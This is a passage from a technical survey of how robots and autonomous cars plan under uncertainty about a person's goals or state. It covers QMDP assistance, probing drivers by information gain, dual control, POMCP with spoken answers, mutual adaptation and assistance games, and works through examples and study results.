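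Srinivasa is an author of all these papers, which agree on the principle and differ only on what the pushing results show. Koval and colleagues note that QMDP is optimal if all uncertainty disappears after one action, and that it performs well where information is easy to gather. A fingertip that touches nothing gives almost no information, however long the hand keeps moving straight ahead, while a person holding a joystick can give some in every cycle. Javdani and colleagues may well be right about shared autonomy, but their case depends on people continuing to steer, and the pushing experiments can't show that they will.

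The assumption is weakest when the assistance works well. In the 2015 study, some of the people who preferred the QMDP system let the arm move mostly on its own and pushed only to correct it, so they supplied less evidence than if they had steered the whole way. That does no harm as long as they step in whenever the robot goes wrong.

### Midway between two goals

Both papers by Javdani and colleagues illustrate a position in which QMDP provides no assistance. The hand is exactly midway between two equally likely goals, one directly to its left and the other directly to its right. Moving it a centimetre closer to one goal takes it a centimetre farther from the other. The average gain is zero in both directions, so the robot adds nothing to the person's command.

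The robot starts helping again as one goal becomes more probable than the other. When the probabilities are 60% and 40%, the two pulls differ by 0.2 of full strength, and at 90% and 10% they differ by 0.8. Javdani and colleagues define confidence in this case as the gap between the two probabilities, and assistance increases in proportion to that gap, much as it does in a blending system.

With an even belief and a start on the centre line, QMDP leads the hand straight to the midpoint between the cups. This is a good place for the hand if the person is about to push the joystick. Javdani and colleagues observe that a robot seeking information in shared control would move the arm to where people with different goals would act most differently. When the cups were 60° apart, a 1 cm push towards the left one wasted 0.5 cm for someone who wanted the right one. At the midpoint, the same push wastes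 2 cm.

Nudging the arm to the left would not reveal more under their human model, because people in that model react to the arm's position and not to what the robot seems to be doing. Even an exact planner using the model would wait for the next push here, as QMDP does.

QMDP can leave the robot waiting indefinitely if the person doesn't push. Suppose each cycle of waiting carries a penalty of 1, the wrong cup a penalty of 10 and the right cup none. If the robot considers both cups equally likely, choosing one has an average penalty of 5. QMDP scores waiting at 1, because it assumes the goal will be known afterwards. If the person does nothing, the belief doesn't change, so QMDP chooses to wait again. After five cycles, the total penalty for waiting equals the average penalty for guessing immediately. The robot keeps waiting until its belief in one cup passes 90%, which will never happen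 if the person is waiting for the robot to move first.

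## Acting to make the person reveal their state

If a robot arm and a person each wait for the other to move first, the arm will never find out which cup the person wants. Two drivers who reach a four-way stop together can get stuck in the same way, until one of them inches forward and watches how the other reacts. Sadigh and colleagues wanted a robot car to plan such moves without an engineer scripting them.

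Probing is most useful when people with different hidden states act alike until something provokes them, as attentive and distracted drivers do on an open road. A self-driving car that doesn't probe may not detect the difference until it is already merging, when a mistake is most dangerous. If it edges towards the lane earlier, while it can still pull back, it gets similar evidence at less risk. A car that holds back until it can tell the drivers apart may also miss its exit.

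People also probe each other. In *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering*, Ji, Pan and colleagues (2025) gave 20 adults 50 seconds to investigate the personality of a figure in a computer game, using only their own figure's movements. All 20 approached it. They were not especially good at this, and 40% caused more than three collisions.

### Predicting how each kind of driver would react

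A robot can plan a probe only if it can predict the reactions it might get. Sadigh and colleagues give the human driver a reward function R_g that depends on the hidden state g, here attentive or distracted. Let u_R be the robot car's actions over the next few steps, u_H the driver's actions, and x the current positions and speeds of both cars. The predicted reaction is

u_H*(g) = the actions u_H with the highest R_g(x, u_R, u_H)

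The model assumes that the driver knows the robot's short-term plan and responds to it as well as possible. Real driving is closer to a game in which each driver tries to influence the other. *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017) gives two reasons for avoiding the full game: it is intractable, and people's everyday behaviour tends not to match its equilibrium, in which each side's plan is the best reply to the other's.

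The researchers recorded people driving in a simulator and used inverse reinforcement learning to find a reward function that would explain their behaviour. The learned function rewarded staying on the road, keeping to the centre of a lane, making progress and avoiding other cars. To model a distracted driver, the researchers lowered the weight on avoiding other cars by hand, rather than learning it from recordings of distracted people.

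In a separate study with ten drivers, Sadigh tested whether people respond to a robot car roughly as such a model predicts. When the car planned to slow people down by merging in front of them, they drove more slowly than in a control condition, though their reactions did not exactly match the model's predictions.

### Measuring what a reaction reveals

The robot scores a reaction by how much uncertainty it would remove. Entropy measures the uncertainty in a belief:

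H(b) = −Σ b(g) · log₂ b(g)

With two possible states, the entropy is 1 bit when both are equally likely and 0 when the robot is certain of one.

Suppose the robot considers a driver equally likely to be attentive or distracted, and is thinking of nudging into the driver's lane. An attentive driver would brake 90% of the time and a distracted one 10% of the time. If the driver brakes,

P(attentive | brakes) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

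H = −0.9 · log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 · log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

If the driver doesn't brake, the belief becomes 90% distracted and the entropy is again 0.47 bits. The nudge therefore removes 0.53 bits of uncertainty whether or not the driver brakes. Staying in lane removes none if both kinds of driver would carry on.

A second nudge provides less information. Suppose the robot starts out 90% sure that the driver is attentive. There is an 82% chance that the driver brakes again, which would raise that probability to about 99% and lower the entropy to 0.10 bits. There is an 18% chance that the driver doesn't brake, which would bring the probability back to 50% and the entropy back to 1 bit. The average entropy afterwards is 0.26 bits, so the second nudge removes about 0.21 bits.

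Sadigh and colleagues add this information gain to the robot's ordinary reward for driving well:

reward for one step = H(b_t) − H(b_{t+1}) + λ · r_task

The driving reward r_task uses the current belief, and λ is a fixed weight. Over a plan of several steps, the intermediate entropies cancel, leaving only the first and last. The robot can't change the first, so maximising the information part of the reward means minimising the expected entropy at the end of the plan.

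### Searching for a good probe

The robot plans several steps ahead, carries out the first, observes the driver, updates its belief and plans again. Engineers call this receding-horizon planning or model predictive control. Steering and acceleration are continuous, so the robot cannot try every plan. It starts with one and repeatedly adjusts it along the gradient, the direction that raises the score fastest.

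A change in the robot's plan affects the score R directly and also through the driver's reaction. The gradient for each possible hidden state has a term for both effects:

dR/du_R = ∂R/∂u_R + ∂R/∂u_H · du_H*/du_R

The last factor says how the driver's best reaction shifts when the robot's plan shifts. At the best reaction, the slope of R_g with respect to u_H is zero, and it has to stay zero as the robot's plan changes. For a single action on each side, this gives

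du_H*/du_R = −(∂²R_g / ∂u_H ∂u_R) / (∂²R_g / ∂u_H²)

Suppose the robot edges a distance r into the lane, the driver brakes by an amount h, and the driver's reward is −h² − c(h − r)². The driver dislikes braking but also dislikes braking too little for the intrusion, and c is the weight on the second concern. The driver's best response is h = r · c/(1 + c). Each extra unit of intrusion therefore produces 0.8 units of braking from an attentive driver with c = 4, but only 0.2 from a distracted one with c = 0.25. Because a larger intrusion makes the two drivers easier to tell apart, the information term increases with r, and the robot intrudes further until the loss in driving reward outweighs the gain in information.

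The calculation overestimates how informative some probes are. For each hidden state, the planner uses only the driver's best reaction, as if drivers in that state always reacted that way. For the second nudge in the example, this would predict a gain of 0.28 bits instead of 0.21.

### Nudging, braking and inching forward

Sadigh and colleagues tried the method in three driving scenes. In the first, the robot car nudges into the lane of a human driver beside it on a highway. An attentive driver slows down or speeds up to stay clear, while a distracted one keeps the same speed and gets closer to the robot. In the second, also on a highway, the robot car brakes slightly in front of the human driver. An attentive driver slows down too, while a distracted one struggles to keep a safe distance. In the third, the robot car inches forward at an intersection, and an attentive driver slows down to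 let it through.

The robot changes its behaviour as its belief about the driver changes, though nobody programmed the manoeuvres individually. When the driver turned out to be distracted, the robot moved back into its own lane, braked less, or stopped at the intersection and reversed to make room.

In simulations with drivers who followed the model, the probing robot estimated the driver's state more accurately than a passive one in every scene. The passive robot sometimes mistook distracted drivers for attentive ones and vice versa.

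The same planner can also estimate a person's goal. In Sadigh's example, a person driving beside the robot car may or may not want to move into its lane. The robot slows down slightly and shifts away, which makes room. A person who wants to merge then starts to do so, which reveals the goal. In simulation, the person completed the merge sooner than with a passive robot, although the robot was not rewarded for helping. *Balanced Information Gathering and Goal-Oriented Actions in Shared Autonomy* applies information gathering to teleoperation, where Sadigh and colleagues had expected it to be useful.

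### A study with eight drivers

The researchers then replaced the simulated drivers with eight people, two women and six men aged 21 to 26, who all had a licence and at least two years of driving experience. Participants used a steering wheel and pedals to drive in a two-dimensional simulator. Each person drove in four conditions, attentive or distracted and with an active or a passive robot, and the researchers balanced the order. Participants watched the road and tried to avoid collisions in the attentive conditions, and played a game on a mobile phone in the distracted ones. During each drive, the researchers recorded the probability the robot assigned to the driver being attentive.

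Over both kinds of robot, the probability assigned to "attentive" averaged 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones (F = 3080.3, p < 0.0001), which confirms that the robots' beliefs reflected the difference between the drivers. The interaction between the type of robot and the driver's state, which compares probing with passive estimation, was also significant (F = 1444.8). Follow-up tests found that all four conditions differed from one another (each p < 0.0001). The active robot assigned "attentive" a higher probability than the passive robot did when the driver was attentive and a lower one when the driver was distracted, so it was closer to the truth in both cases. Sadigh and colleagues show the size of this advantage in graphs but give no separate averages for the two robots.

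F values this large from eight people suggest that the analysis used many readings of the belief from each drive. Successive readings are nearly the same measurement, so the p-values probably overstate the evidence from eight young drivers in a simulator. Still, probing helped in all three scenes, as it had in the simulations.

The comparison may also overstate the benefit of probing, because the passive robot had little reason to interact. It was rewarded for avoiding collisions, so it stayed in its lane on the highway and didn't move at the intersection. A passive robot with a strong reason to cross might have crept forward anyway and provoked the same reaction as a side effect, much as a QMDP arm moves between two cups because that path is shorter.

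### Whether the better estimate pays off

Sadigh and colleagues claimed only that their method improved the estimate of the person, and they chose the weight λ by experiment. The 2017 thesis makes the same limited claim and adds that different weights will lead to different performance.

The journal version, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), added an analysis of how active estimation affects the robot's actual reward. According to the abstract, active estimation improves efficiency as well as estimation. But a higher reward in a few driving scenes is not enough to determine what λ should be for another task.

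The driving reward also has to keep the car's probing actions safe. Sadigh found the robot's ordinary reward function insufficient in some experiments, where the car came dangerously close to the human's vehicle, collided with it or went off the road.

### Paying for information the robot doesn't need

A fixed weight gives every bit of information the same value, whatever the robot could do with it. Suppose one bit is worth 4 units in the driving objective, and a nudge loses 1 unit through delay and discomfort. The nudge in the earlier example removes 0.53 bits of uncertainty, which adds a bonus of 2.1 units, so the robot nudges.

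Whether the nudge is worthwhile depends on what the robot has to do next. Suppose it must change lanes, and the penalty is 0 for merging in front of an attentive driver, 10 for merging in front of a distracted one, and 4 for dropping behind. If the robot considers the two kinds of driver equally likely, merging has an average penalty of 5, so it drops behind. After a nudge, it merges if the driver brakes, with an average penalty of 1, and otherwise drops behind. The overall average falls from 4 to 2.5. This reduction of 1.5 exceeds the nudge's own penalty of 1, so the nudge is worth making.

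Now suppose the robot will stay in its own lane for the rest of the trip. It would drive the same way whether the other driver was attentive or distracted, so the nudge doesn't help. But the bonus is still 2.1 because entropy measures only how uncertain the robot is, not whether the uncertainty matters, so the robot still nudges.

The fixed value per bit can also be too low. If the penalties for merging and dropping behind were ten times as high, the nudge would save 15 units. But if the nudge itself carried a penalty of 3 units, the robot would decline it, because the information bonus would be only 2.1. No single value works in both cases. The robot avoids the useless nudge only if a bit is worth less than about 1.9 units, and makes the valuable one only if a bit is worth more than about 5.6.

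The waste is limited when the hidden state is fixed and has only two values. The robot can remove at most 1 bit of uncertainty in total, so if the bonus is 4 units per bit, it will give up no more than 4 units on average. The limit rises as the robot distinguishes more possibilities, including ones that make no difference. An assistive arm that treats two identical mugs as separate goals earns a bonus for finding out which one the person means, even if the person would be happy with either.

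An exact POMDP planner values information only for how much it improves later decisions. Dual control similarly aims to balance gathering information against doing the task. Javdani's doctoral thesis, *Acting under Uncertainty for Information Gathering and Shared Autonomy*, instead proposes reducing uncertainty just enough to make a decision. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) object that maximising information gain leads a robot to take many wrong actions when different goals begin with the same steps.

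### Probing a crowd

The driving method predicts one person's reaction by solving an optimisation problem nested inside the robot's own planning problem, and a five-step plan already takes about 0.3 seconds. Ji and colleagues wanted a robot to do this with dozens of people. The hidden state is each person's personality, described on three scales that the psychologist Hans Eysenck proposed: psychoticism, extraversion and neuroticism. Earlier research had linked these scales to the settings of a crowd simulator, in which aggressive figures push ahead and shy ones dodge or wait.

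To avoid the inner optimisation, Ji and colleagues trained a neural network to predict a person's next movement from their surroundings and personality. All the training data came from the crowd simulator. The robot samples many curved paths and predicts, for each one, how everyone nearby would react and what its estimates of them would then be. It chooses the path with the lowest total cost, takes the first step and plans again. Planning ten steps took 0.075 seconds with one person and 0.463 seconds with 30.

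The cost function combines progress along a patrol route (weighted 0.0005), collision avoidance (0.04) and the change in entropy for everyone in view (1). Ji and colleagues set these weights by hand. The terms have different scales, so their weights do not show their relative importance. The robot tends to approach strangers because it has little left to learn about people it has already met. In a crowd where new people keep arriving, the information bonus may never run out. That is acceptable for this robot, whose main purpose is to estimate personality, but it would be a problem for a delivery robot.

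When the planner predicts how a person will move, it does rely on a single estimate, the average personality under its belief. If someone is equally likely to be shy or aggressive, it predicts the reaction of a person halfway between, so it may misjudge how well a probe would distinguish the two.

In simulation, Ji and colleagues compared the robot with a version that had no information term, using a square room and a ring-shaped corridor with between one and 100 people. On average, probing reduced the error in the estimated personalities by 29.2% and the entropy by 79.9%.

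| People | Close encounters observed | Error | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 / 2,029 | 3.456 / 1.674 | 4.077 / 0.051 |
| 5 | 794 / 3,655 | 2.834 / 2.195 | 2.931 / 0.003 |
| 10 | 1,690 / 11,804 | 2.724 / 1.882 | 3.189 / 0.064 |
| 30 | 12,137 / 19,024 | 2.799 / 1.997 | 2.405 / 0.334 |
| 100 | 103,012 / 96,275 | 2.130 / 1.847 | 1.191 / 0.588 |

Probing cut the error by about half in both environments with one person, but with 100 people it cut the error by 13% in the ring and 6% in the room. People in a dense crowd constantly have to avoid one another, so they reveal much about themselves whatever the robot does. This is consistent with Javdani and colleagues' argument for passive estimation with a joystick.

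A more certain belief is not necessarily more accurate, and an objective that only minimises entropy does not penalise a belief for being confident but wrong. In the table, the probing robot's entropy fell almost to zero with five people, but its error was slightly higher than that of the much less certain passive robot among 100 people. Some of the remaining error may come from random noise in the simulated people's movement, which the planner's predictions left out, and from the limited set of personalities the robot could choose from.

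Ji and colleagues then tested the robot with the 20 adults, aged 22 to 31. Each completed a 48-question personality test and steered a figure through a simulated crowd for 160 seconds. The robot's estimates correlated moderately with the test scores (0.47, p < 0.001). When the researchers reduced the scores to two classes, aggressive and shy, the robot classified 14 of the 20 participants correctly (70%). Calling everyone aggressive would have been correct for 11 (55%). This part of the study had no passive robot for comparison, so it doesn't show how much probing contributed.

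A second study did compare the two robots, using human observers. The same 20 people watched videos of simulated crowds that contained either a probing or a passive robot, and judged whether highlighted figures were aggressive or shy, or answered that it was hard to decide. They were right 81.5% of the time with the probing robot and 63.9% with the passive one (p < 0.001), and they found the judgement less than half as difficult with the probing robot. Most of the advantage came from sparse crowds. With five figures, accuracy was 78.8% with the probing robot and 40.9% with the passive one. With 30 figures, it was already 83.3% with the passive robot. Because a crowd simulator determined how the figures behaved, the study shows only that probing draws out behaviour people can interpret from simulated figures.

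Finally, seven autistic participants aged 9 to 20 and eight neurotypical participants aged 10 to 16 each played a version of the game six times. The robot's estimates were more extreme for the autistic group (p < 0.05), which Ji and colleagues attribute to more repetitive movement. The groups also differed in sex and in intelligence scores, and the experiment again had no passive robot for comparison.

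For these sessions, the researchers replaced the fixed weight on information with one that fell as the robot spent time close to the participant and recovered slowly when the robot moved away. This was meant to make the game more comfortable, and it does prevent constant probing. But the weight depends only on how long the robot has been nearby, so it falls just as quickly when the robot still has something important to learn.

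## Weighing information against the task in one plan

If a planner works out how each possible reaction would change what it does next, it doesn't need a bonus for information or a weight to tune. The nudge before the lane change was worth making because it reduced the expected penalty by 1.5 units and added a penalty of only 1. That reduction of 1.5 is the *value of information*. Unlike a fixed bonus per bit, it rises and falls with the stakes of the task.

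The planner uses the same comparison to decide when to stop nudging. After the driver has braked once, the robot assigns a 90% probability to the driver being attentive, and merging has an expected penalty of 1. A second nudge would lower that only to 0.82 and would incur another penalty of 1, so the robot merges.

In 1960 the control theorist Alexander Feldbaum named this kind of problem *dual control*. A controller for an unfamiliar system has to run it as well as present knowledge allows, and also experiment with it to run it better later. These aims can conflict. Someone driving a new car wants a smooth trip, but may brake hard once on an empty road to learn how the brakes respond. Feldbaum showed that dynamic programming gives the best compromise in principle, though the computation is often impractical. The exact POMDP equation applies the same principle to a hidden human state.

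### Adapting and planning to learn

A controller can learn, and even plan for what it will have learned, without being a dual controller. A dual controller's plan also accounts for how its own actions affect what it learns. Suppose two robot cars both plan to merge if the driver is attentive and to drop back otherwise. The first car's planner assumes that the car will find out whether the driver is attentive whatever it does. The planner therefore assigns a nudge a penalty of 1 and no benefit, so the car stays in its lane and waits. The second car is a dual controller because its planner predicts that the driver will reveal nothing until the car nudges, and so counts the information as a result of the nudge.

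In *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction*, Hu and Fisac (2022) call most planners for robots that interact with people "passively adaptive", like the first car. They distinguish two ways to build a dual controller. *Explicit* dual control adds a term that rewards probing, as Sadigh and colleagues did with entropy. *Implicit* dual control approximates the full dynamic-programming calculation, and any probing results from doing so. Explicit methods are generally easier to formulate and solve, but the designer has to invent the probing term and choose its weight.

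### A tree of possible reactions

Hu and Fisac take the implicit route. In one of their scenes, a robot car tries to overtake a human driver on a highway. The robot doesn't know how focused the driver is, or whether the driver prefers the left or the right lane. The human model mixes two kinds of behaviour:

human action = θ_D · (distracted action) + θ_F · (focused action)

The robot has to estimate the lane preference, which has two possible values, and the weights θ_D and θ_F, which can take any value. When the robot tries to merge, a driver makes room for it if focused but not if distracted.

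The planner builds a tree of scenarios. The root holds the current positions of the cars and the robot's current belief. Each branch is a sampled combination of lane preference, weights and random noise, and therefore one way the driver might react. At the end of the branch, the planner updates the belief as if it had really seen that reaction. The robot gets a separate action at every such node, and an optimiser adjusts all these actions together to minimise

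Σ P(node) · cost(node)

An ordinary scenario tree fixes the probabilities and the sampled reactions before the optimiser starts. In this tree, both depend on the robot's own actions through the belief update. If the optimiser moves the robot's planned first step closer to the driver, and this makes the reactions of drivers with different lane preferences differ more, the beliefs at the next nodes become more certain. The robot's later actions can then suit the driver better. Their lower costs count towards the plan's total cost, so the optimiser keeps moving the first step closer for as long as the total falls.

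The tree grows exponentially with the number of steps. With four sampled reactions at each node, six steps would give 4,096 endings. Hu and Fisac therefore let the tree branch only during the first few steps, then extend each scenario in a single line. In these *exploitation steps*, the simulated robot uses what it has learned in its scenario but learns nothing more from the driver. With two branching steps followed by four exploitation steps, as in one of their illustrations, the tree has 16 endings.

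This shortcut limits which probes the planner can value. In their simulations a step lasts 0.2 seconds, so two branching steps would cover 0.4 seconds, and the planner would give a probe no credit for a reaction that came later. The robot replans at every step, but each new plan has the same short period for learning.

Hu and Fisac prove that their policy has the *dual control effect*, which they define as a control's ability to change, with nonzero probability, the variance (or a higher moment) of a hidden quantity or the entropy of a hidden category. Their proof uses the belief update, where the robot's action affects both the variance of the weights and the probability of each lane preference. In the linear problems for which certainty equivalence is exact, no control has this effect. The theorem establishes that the robot's actions can affect its uncertainty, but not that the planner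 picks the best amount of probing. With few samples and a short tree, the balance between probing and the task is only approximate.

### Simulated overtaking

The experiments compared five planners on simulated roads, all with the same cost function and the same method for inferring the driver's intent. The first was the implicit dual controller. The second added the entropy bonus of Sadigh and colleagues, with a carefully tuned weight. The third used a scenario tree but did not update beliefs from the simulated reactions. The fourth planned on a single estimate. The fifth inferred which game-theoretic equilibrium the driver was following and aligned its own strategy with it.

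Hu and Fisac ran 100 trials of the overtaking scene for each setting of each planner, varying the starting positions, the driver's hidden state and the random disturbances. The implicit planner collided in fewer than 15% of trials even at its least cautious setting. The planner with the entropy bonus also kept collisions low, but its driving cost was consistently higher. The planners that did not probe had a worse trade-off between driving cost and collisions.

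In one trial, the implicit planner approached along the centre of the road, where the driver's reaction was informative and the robot could still move to either side. When the driver's lane preference changed after six seconds, the robot turned sharply and avoided a crash, while all three planners without probing crashed. In another trial, the implicit planner overtook in six seconds, but the equilibrium planner stayed behind the driver for the full ten seconds because it never learned that the driver would make room.

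| Planner | Time per decision, one person | Time per decision, three people |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit dual control | 0.478 s | 4.03 s |
| Entropy bonus | 0.481 s | 4.17 s |
| Scenario tree without learning | 0.184 s | 1.37 s |
| Single estimate | 0.333 s | 0.775 s |
| Equilibrium inference | 1.92 s | 19.3 s |

Replacing the bonus with the implicit calculation therefore added no computing time. But 0.478 seconds is more than twice the length of a time step, so this code, which ran in MATLAB on a desktop computer, was too slow to control a real car. The results also favour the planner because the simulated drivers followed the same kind of game-theoretic model that the planner used to predict them. The planners penalised collisions but did not rule them out, and a collision rate near 15% would be unacceptable on a road.

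### Searching while the robot acts

When a robot chooses from a short list of actions, such as which object to hand over, it can search through simulated futures instead of adjusting a continuous path. *Online* search starts again from the current belief whenever the robot has to act, so it spends no time on beliefs that never arise.

Gopalan and Tellex, in *Modeling and Solving Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks Using POMDPs*, explain how this works in POMCP. The planner stores the belief as a collection of guesses at the full state, including what the person wants. It draws one guess at random and tries an action in a simulator, which returns the next state, a reward and an observation, such as something the person might say. The planner follows the branch for that observation and tries another action, repeating this until it reaches a part of the tree it has not explored. It then finishes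 the simulation with a simple default policy and adds the result to the average for every action along the way. After many simulations, the robot takes the action with the best average.

The planner mostly simulates actions that have done well so far, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried. This bonus only guides the search, and the robot receives no reward for learning about the person.

Information has value in this search because the simulated robot cannot see which guess the planner drew and has to choose its next action from the observations alone. If people with different goals would answer a question differently, the simulations split into separate branches, and the robot can act differently in each. A QMDP planner would assign no value to the information gained by asking.

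Standard POMCP handles speech poorly. After the person replies, it keeps only the guesses for which the simulator produced exactly the same observation. People seldom repeat a sentence word for word, so the planner may run out of guesses and then act at random. Gopalan and Tellex instead weight each guess by how probable it makes the sentence the robot heard. They also limit the number of observation branches after each action, because otherwise almost every simulation would start a new branch and no average would be reliable.

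One test of the modified search used a robot that helps someone change a baby's diaper. The baby has a 50% chance of a rash, which the robot cannot see, and the robot must decide whether to fetch ointment as well as a diaper. With 35 possible sentences from the person, the modified search had an average cost of 2.4 after planning for 25 milliseconds. A solver that computes its whole policy in advance reached the same cost but took about 195 seconds. Standard POMCP took 46 milliseconds and had an average cost of 4.2. These averages come from ten runs of a problem with only 14 states, but they show why designers prefer online search when a robot has to reply promptly.

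In a second version, the robot lost 10 points if it made a decision about the ointment without asking first. A penalty that large almost forces the robot to ask, so the designer has decided in advance that the answer is worth having.

### What a question is worth

In *Reducing Errors in Object-Fetching Interactions through Social Feedback*, Whitney, Rosen and colleagues instead penalize their robot for asking a question. The robot listens to a person's request, watches where they point and then picks an item from a table. It earns 10 points for the right item and loses 12.5 for the wrong one. It loses 6 points for pointing at an item and asking "this one?", and 1 for waiting.

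Suppose the person asks for a spoon, there are two on the table, and the robot considers them equally likely. The robot's model assumes that people answer questions correctly 99% of the time, so

Pick now = 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 12.5 = −1.25

Ask, then pick = −6 + 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 12.5 ≈ 3.8

The robot should ask. If it thinks one spoon has probability p, picking that spoon at once earns 22.5p − 12.5 points on average. Assuming that waiting would bring no new evidence, this is better than asking when p is above about 72%. If the wrong item lost 50 points, the robot would need to be about 89% sure. These thresholds depend on the points gained or lost by each action, much like the number of times to listen for the tiger.

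The planner chooses each action by looking two actions ahead, the minimum needed to account for how an answer would improve the next pick. With six items, it has 13 possible actions and samples ten observations for each, so two steps produce 16,900 branches. A third step would raise that to about 2.2 million.

Sixteen people tried the robot, each making 54 requests. In a third of the trials, the robot never asked a question. In another third, it always asked at least one and kept asking until it was 95% confident. In the rest, it followed its plan. Half the participants stood close to widely spaced items, so it was clear where they were pointing. The others stood more than three metres away from items only 15 cm apart.

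With the items close together, the planning robot was 11.1 percentage points more accurate than one that never asked questions (p = 0.003) and about a second faster per request than one that always asked (p = 0.03). With the items spread out, every method was more than 97% accurate, and the planning robot was 3.3 seconds faster than the one that always asked. It therefore did about as well as the better fixed rule in each layout, without being told which layout it was in.

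Whitney and colleagues had expected a robot that constantly asked questions to be the most accurate. But the speech software repeatedly transcribed "yes" as "hand", so each extra question risked another misunderstanding. Although the planning robot's model did not include this error, the robot encountered it less often because it asked fewer questions.

Whitney and colleagues still had to tune the penalty for each action. They started from the number of seconds the action took, then adjusted the values in simulations and a small pilot study. Planning this way requires the designer to decide how much to penalize an action instead of how much a bit of information is worth. This is an improvement because the designer can measure how long a question takes.

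### Finding out whether a person will adapt

A robot can also learn about a person by disagreeing with them and seeing whether they give way. Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues studied this in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017), using a joystick-driven arm and two bottles. The robot knows that one bottle is the better choice, perhaps because the other is too heavy to lift safely, but the user may steer towards the other. The hidden human state is the user's goal and their *adaptability* α, the probability that they will switch to the robot's goal when they see the robot heading towards it.

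The model allows five values of the user's adaptability, α: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Suppose they are equally likely at first, so the average is 0.5. The robot moves clearly towards its own bottle, and the user keeps steering towards the other. A user does this with probability 1 − α, so the probabilities of the five values become 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 0%, and the average falls to 0.25. If the user insists again, it falls to about 0.17. The robot would have learned none of this by agreeing with the user.

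In shared autonomy, only the robot's movements have a physical effect, so a planner that scored only which of two bottles the robot reached would ignore the user's joystick. Nikolaidis and colleagues therefore added a penalty of 0.32 points for each step on which the robot appears to disagree with the user. Reaching the better bottle earns 11 points, and reaching the other earns 10. If the user never adapts, four steps of disagreement lose 1.28 points before discounting, which is more than the one point the robot could gain. As a result, the robot keeps moving toward the better bottle against the user's input only while the user seems likely enough to adapt.

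The full model has 520 states, the product of 52 combinations of arm position and recent action, five values of α and two goals. This is small enough for SARSOP, an approximate solver that computes the policy in advance.

Fifty-one people used the arm in one of three conditions. The robot always went for the better bottle in the first, followed the adaptation policy in the second, and helped with whichever bottle the user seemed to want in the third. Before starting, participants chose which bottle they wanted first, and the researchers then made the other one the better choice. Everyone did the task three times.

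Of the 16 people with the adaptive robot, 12 went to the better bottle at least once and nine did so on the last attempt. Of the 17 whose robot simply helped, 15 steered to their original choice every time. The adaptive robot therefore scored higher than the helpful one (p = 0.001), though lower than the robot that never gave way. Participants rated their trust in the adaptive robot 3.94 out of 5, significantly higher than for the robot that never gave way (p = 0.010). Trust in the adaptive and helpful robots did not differ significantly, though with groups this small the study could have missed a moderate difference.

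The study shows that a robot can solve a POMDP over a trait of the user and change what people do without losing much of their trust. It provides less evidence about planning to learn, because the helpful robot had no reason to find out whether anyone was adaptable. A fairer test of dual control would add a robot that updates its estimate of α from whatever happens but never disagrees with the user to improve that estimate. The score also depends on which bottle the researchers decided was better, and the two bottles stood in symmetrical positions.

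### When the person can teach the robot

In the approaches described so far, the person only reacts to the robot. In an *assistance game*, also known as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the person and the robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. A person who understands that the robot is trying to learn can choose actions that teach it.

This makes planning harder. One way to solve the game is to turn it into a POMDP in which a single planner chooses for both players. At each step, it picks an action for the robot and a rule for what the person would do under each possible goal. With |A_H| human actions and |Θ| goals, there are |A_H|^|Θ| rules. In a cooking task with two ingredients and six possible recipes, the person can add either ingredient or do nothing, so there are 3⁶ = 729 rules to consider with each robot action.

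Most of them are pointless, as Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observed. The person knows the goal. If the planner is evaluating a complete plan for the robot, including its response to each human action, it can work out the person's best action directly. Let s be the state including the goal, a the robot's action, h the person's action and plan(h) what the robot does after seeing h. Then

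Q_H(s, h) = Σ T(s, h, a, s′) · V(s′, plan(h))

V(s, plan) = R(s) + γ · max over h of Q_H(s, h)

The planner calculates Q_H for three actions instead of comparing 729 rules. Malik and colleagues prove that the result is still optimal. To handle people who make mistakes, the update can average over the person's possible actions, with better ones more probable, instead of taking the maximum.

The standard method took 4.4 seconds with two recipes and 395 seconds with three, and it ran out of memory at four. The new method took 0.07 seconds with two recipes, 0.11 with three, and 0.31 with six. With four recipes and four ingredients, the same idea raised POMCP's average reward from 0.43 to 0.63, using 30,000 simulations. An average reward of 1 would mean that the pair always made the right meal.

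In the game's solutions, the person deliberately teaches the robot. Suppose the person wants either a sandwich (one meat, two bread) or soup (one meat, one bread, two tomatoes), and the robot begins with the meat. Someone who ignores the robot's uncertainty might add bread for either meal, and the robot would learn little from it. In the solution, a person who wants soup adds a tomato, and one who wants a sandwich does nothing. Doing nothing wastes a turn, but the robot can infer that the person wants a sandwich, because someone who wanted soup would have added a tomato. Pairs who played this way always made the right meal. When the person acted as if alone and the robot only inferred their goal, the pair failed up to half the time.

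Here the person gives up a turn to provide the information, and the robot doesn't need to probe. The gain depends on the person teaching. In simulations with four recipes, pairs succeeded more than 90% of the time when the person taught. When the person acted as if alone, success fell to about 70%, and to about 40% if they also made mistakes. Malik and colleagues found signs in a pilot study that real people do teach, but they describe it as very preliminary.

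### Assistance with far more possible goals

Six recipes are few compared with what people might want from an assistant. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a task based on the video game Minecraft, in which a software assistant that can't see the blueprint helps a person build a house. The building area has 1,100 positions, each holding one of ten block types (counting air). There are about 10^400 possible goals, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns a point, and each mistake loses one.

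No planner can list that many goals, so a neural network learns to predict which block belongs at each position and what the person will do next, based on everything the person and the assistant have done so far. A tree search uses both predictions to simulate the results of each possible move, much as POMCP does with a hand-built simulator. The network in turn learns to choose the moves that the search selects. This method extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go.

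Laidlaw and colleagues simplified the game by fixing the human model first and then training the assistant to respond to it as well as possible, which turns the game back into a POMDP. They based the model on recordings of five people building houses, so the simulated person imitates whatever teaching those people did but does not work out new ways to teach the assistant.

They first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that does not use search. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. The table shows results with a simulated person and unfamiliar houses.

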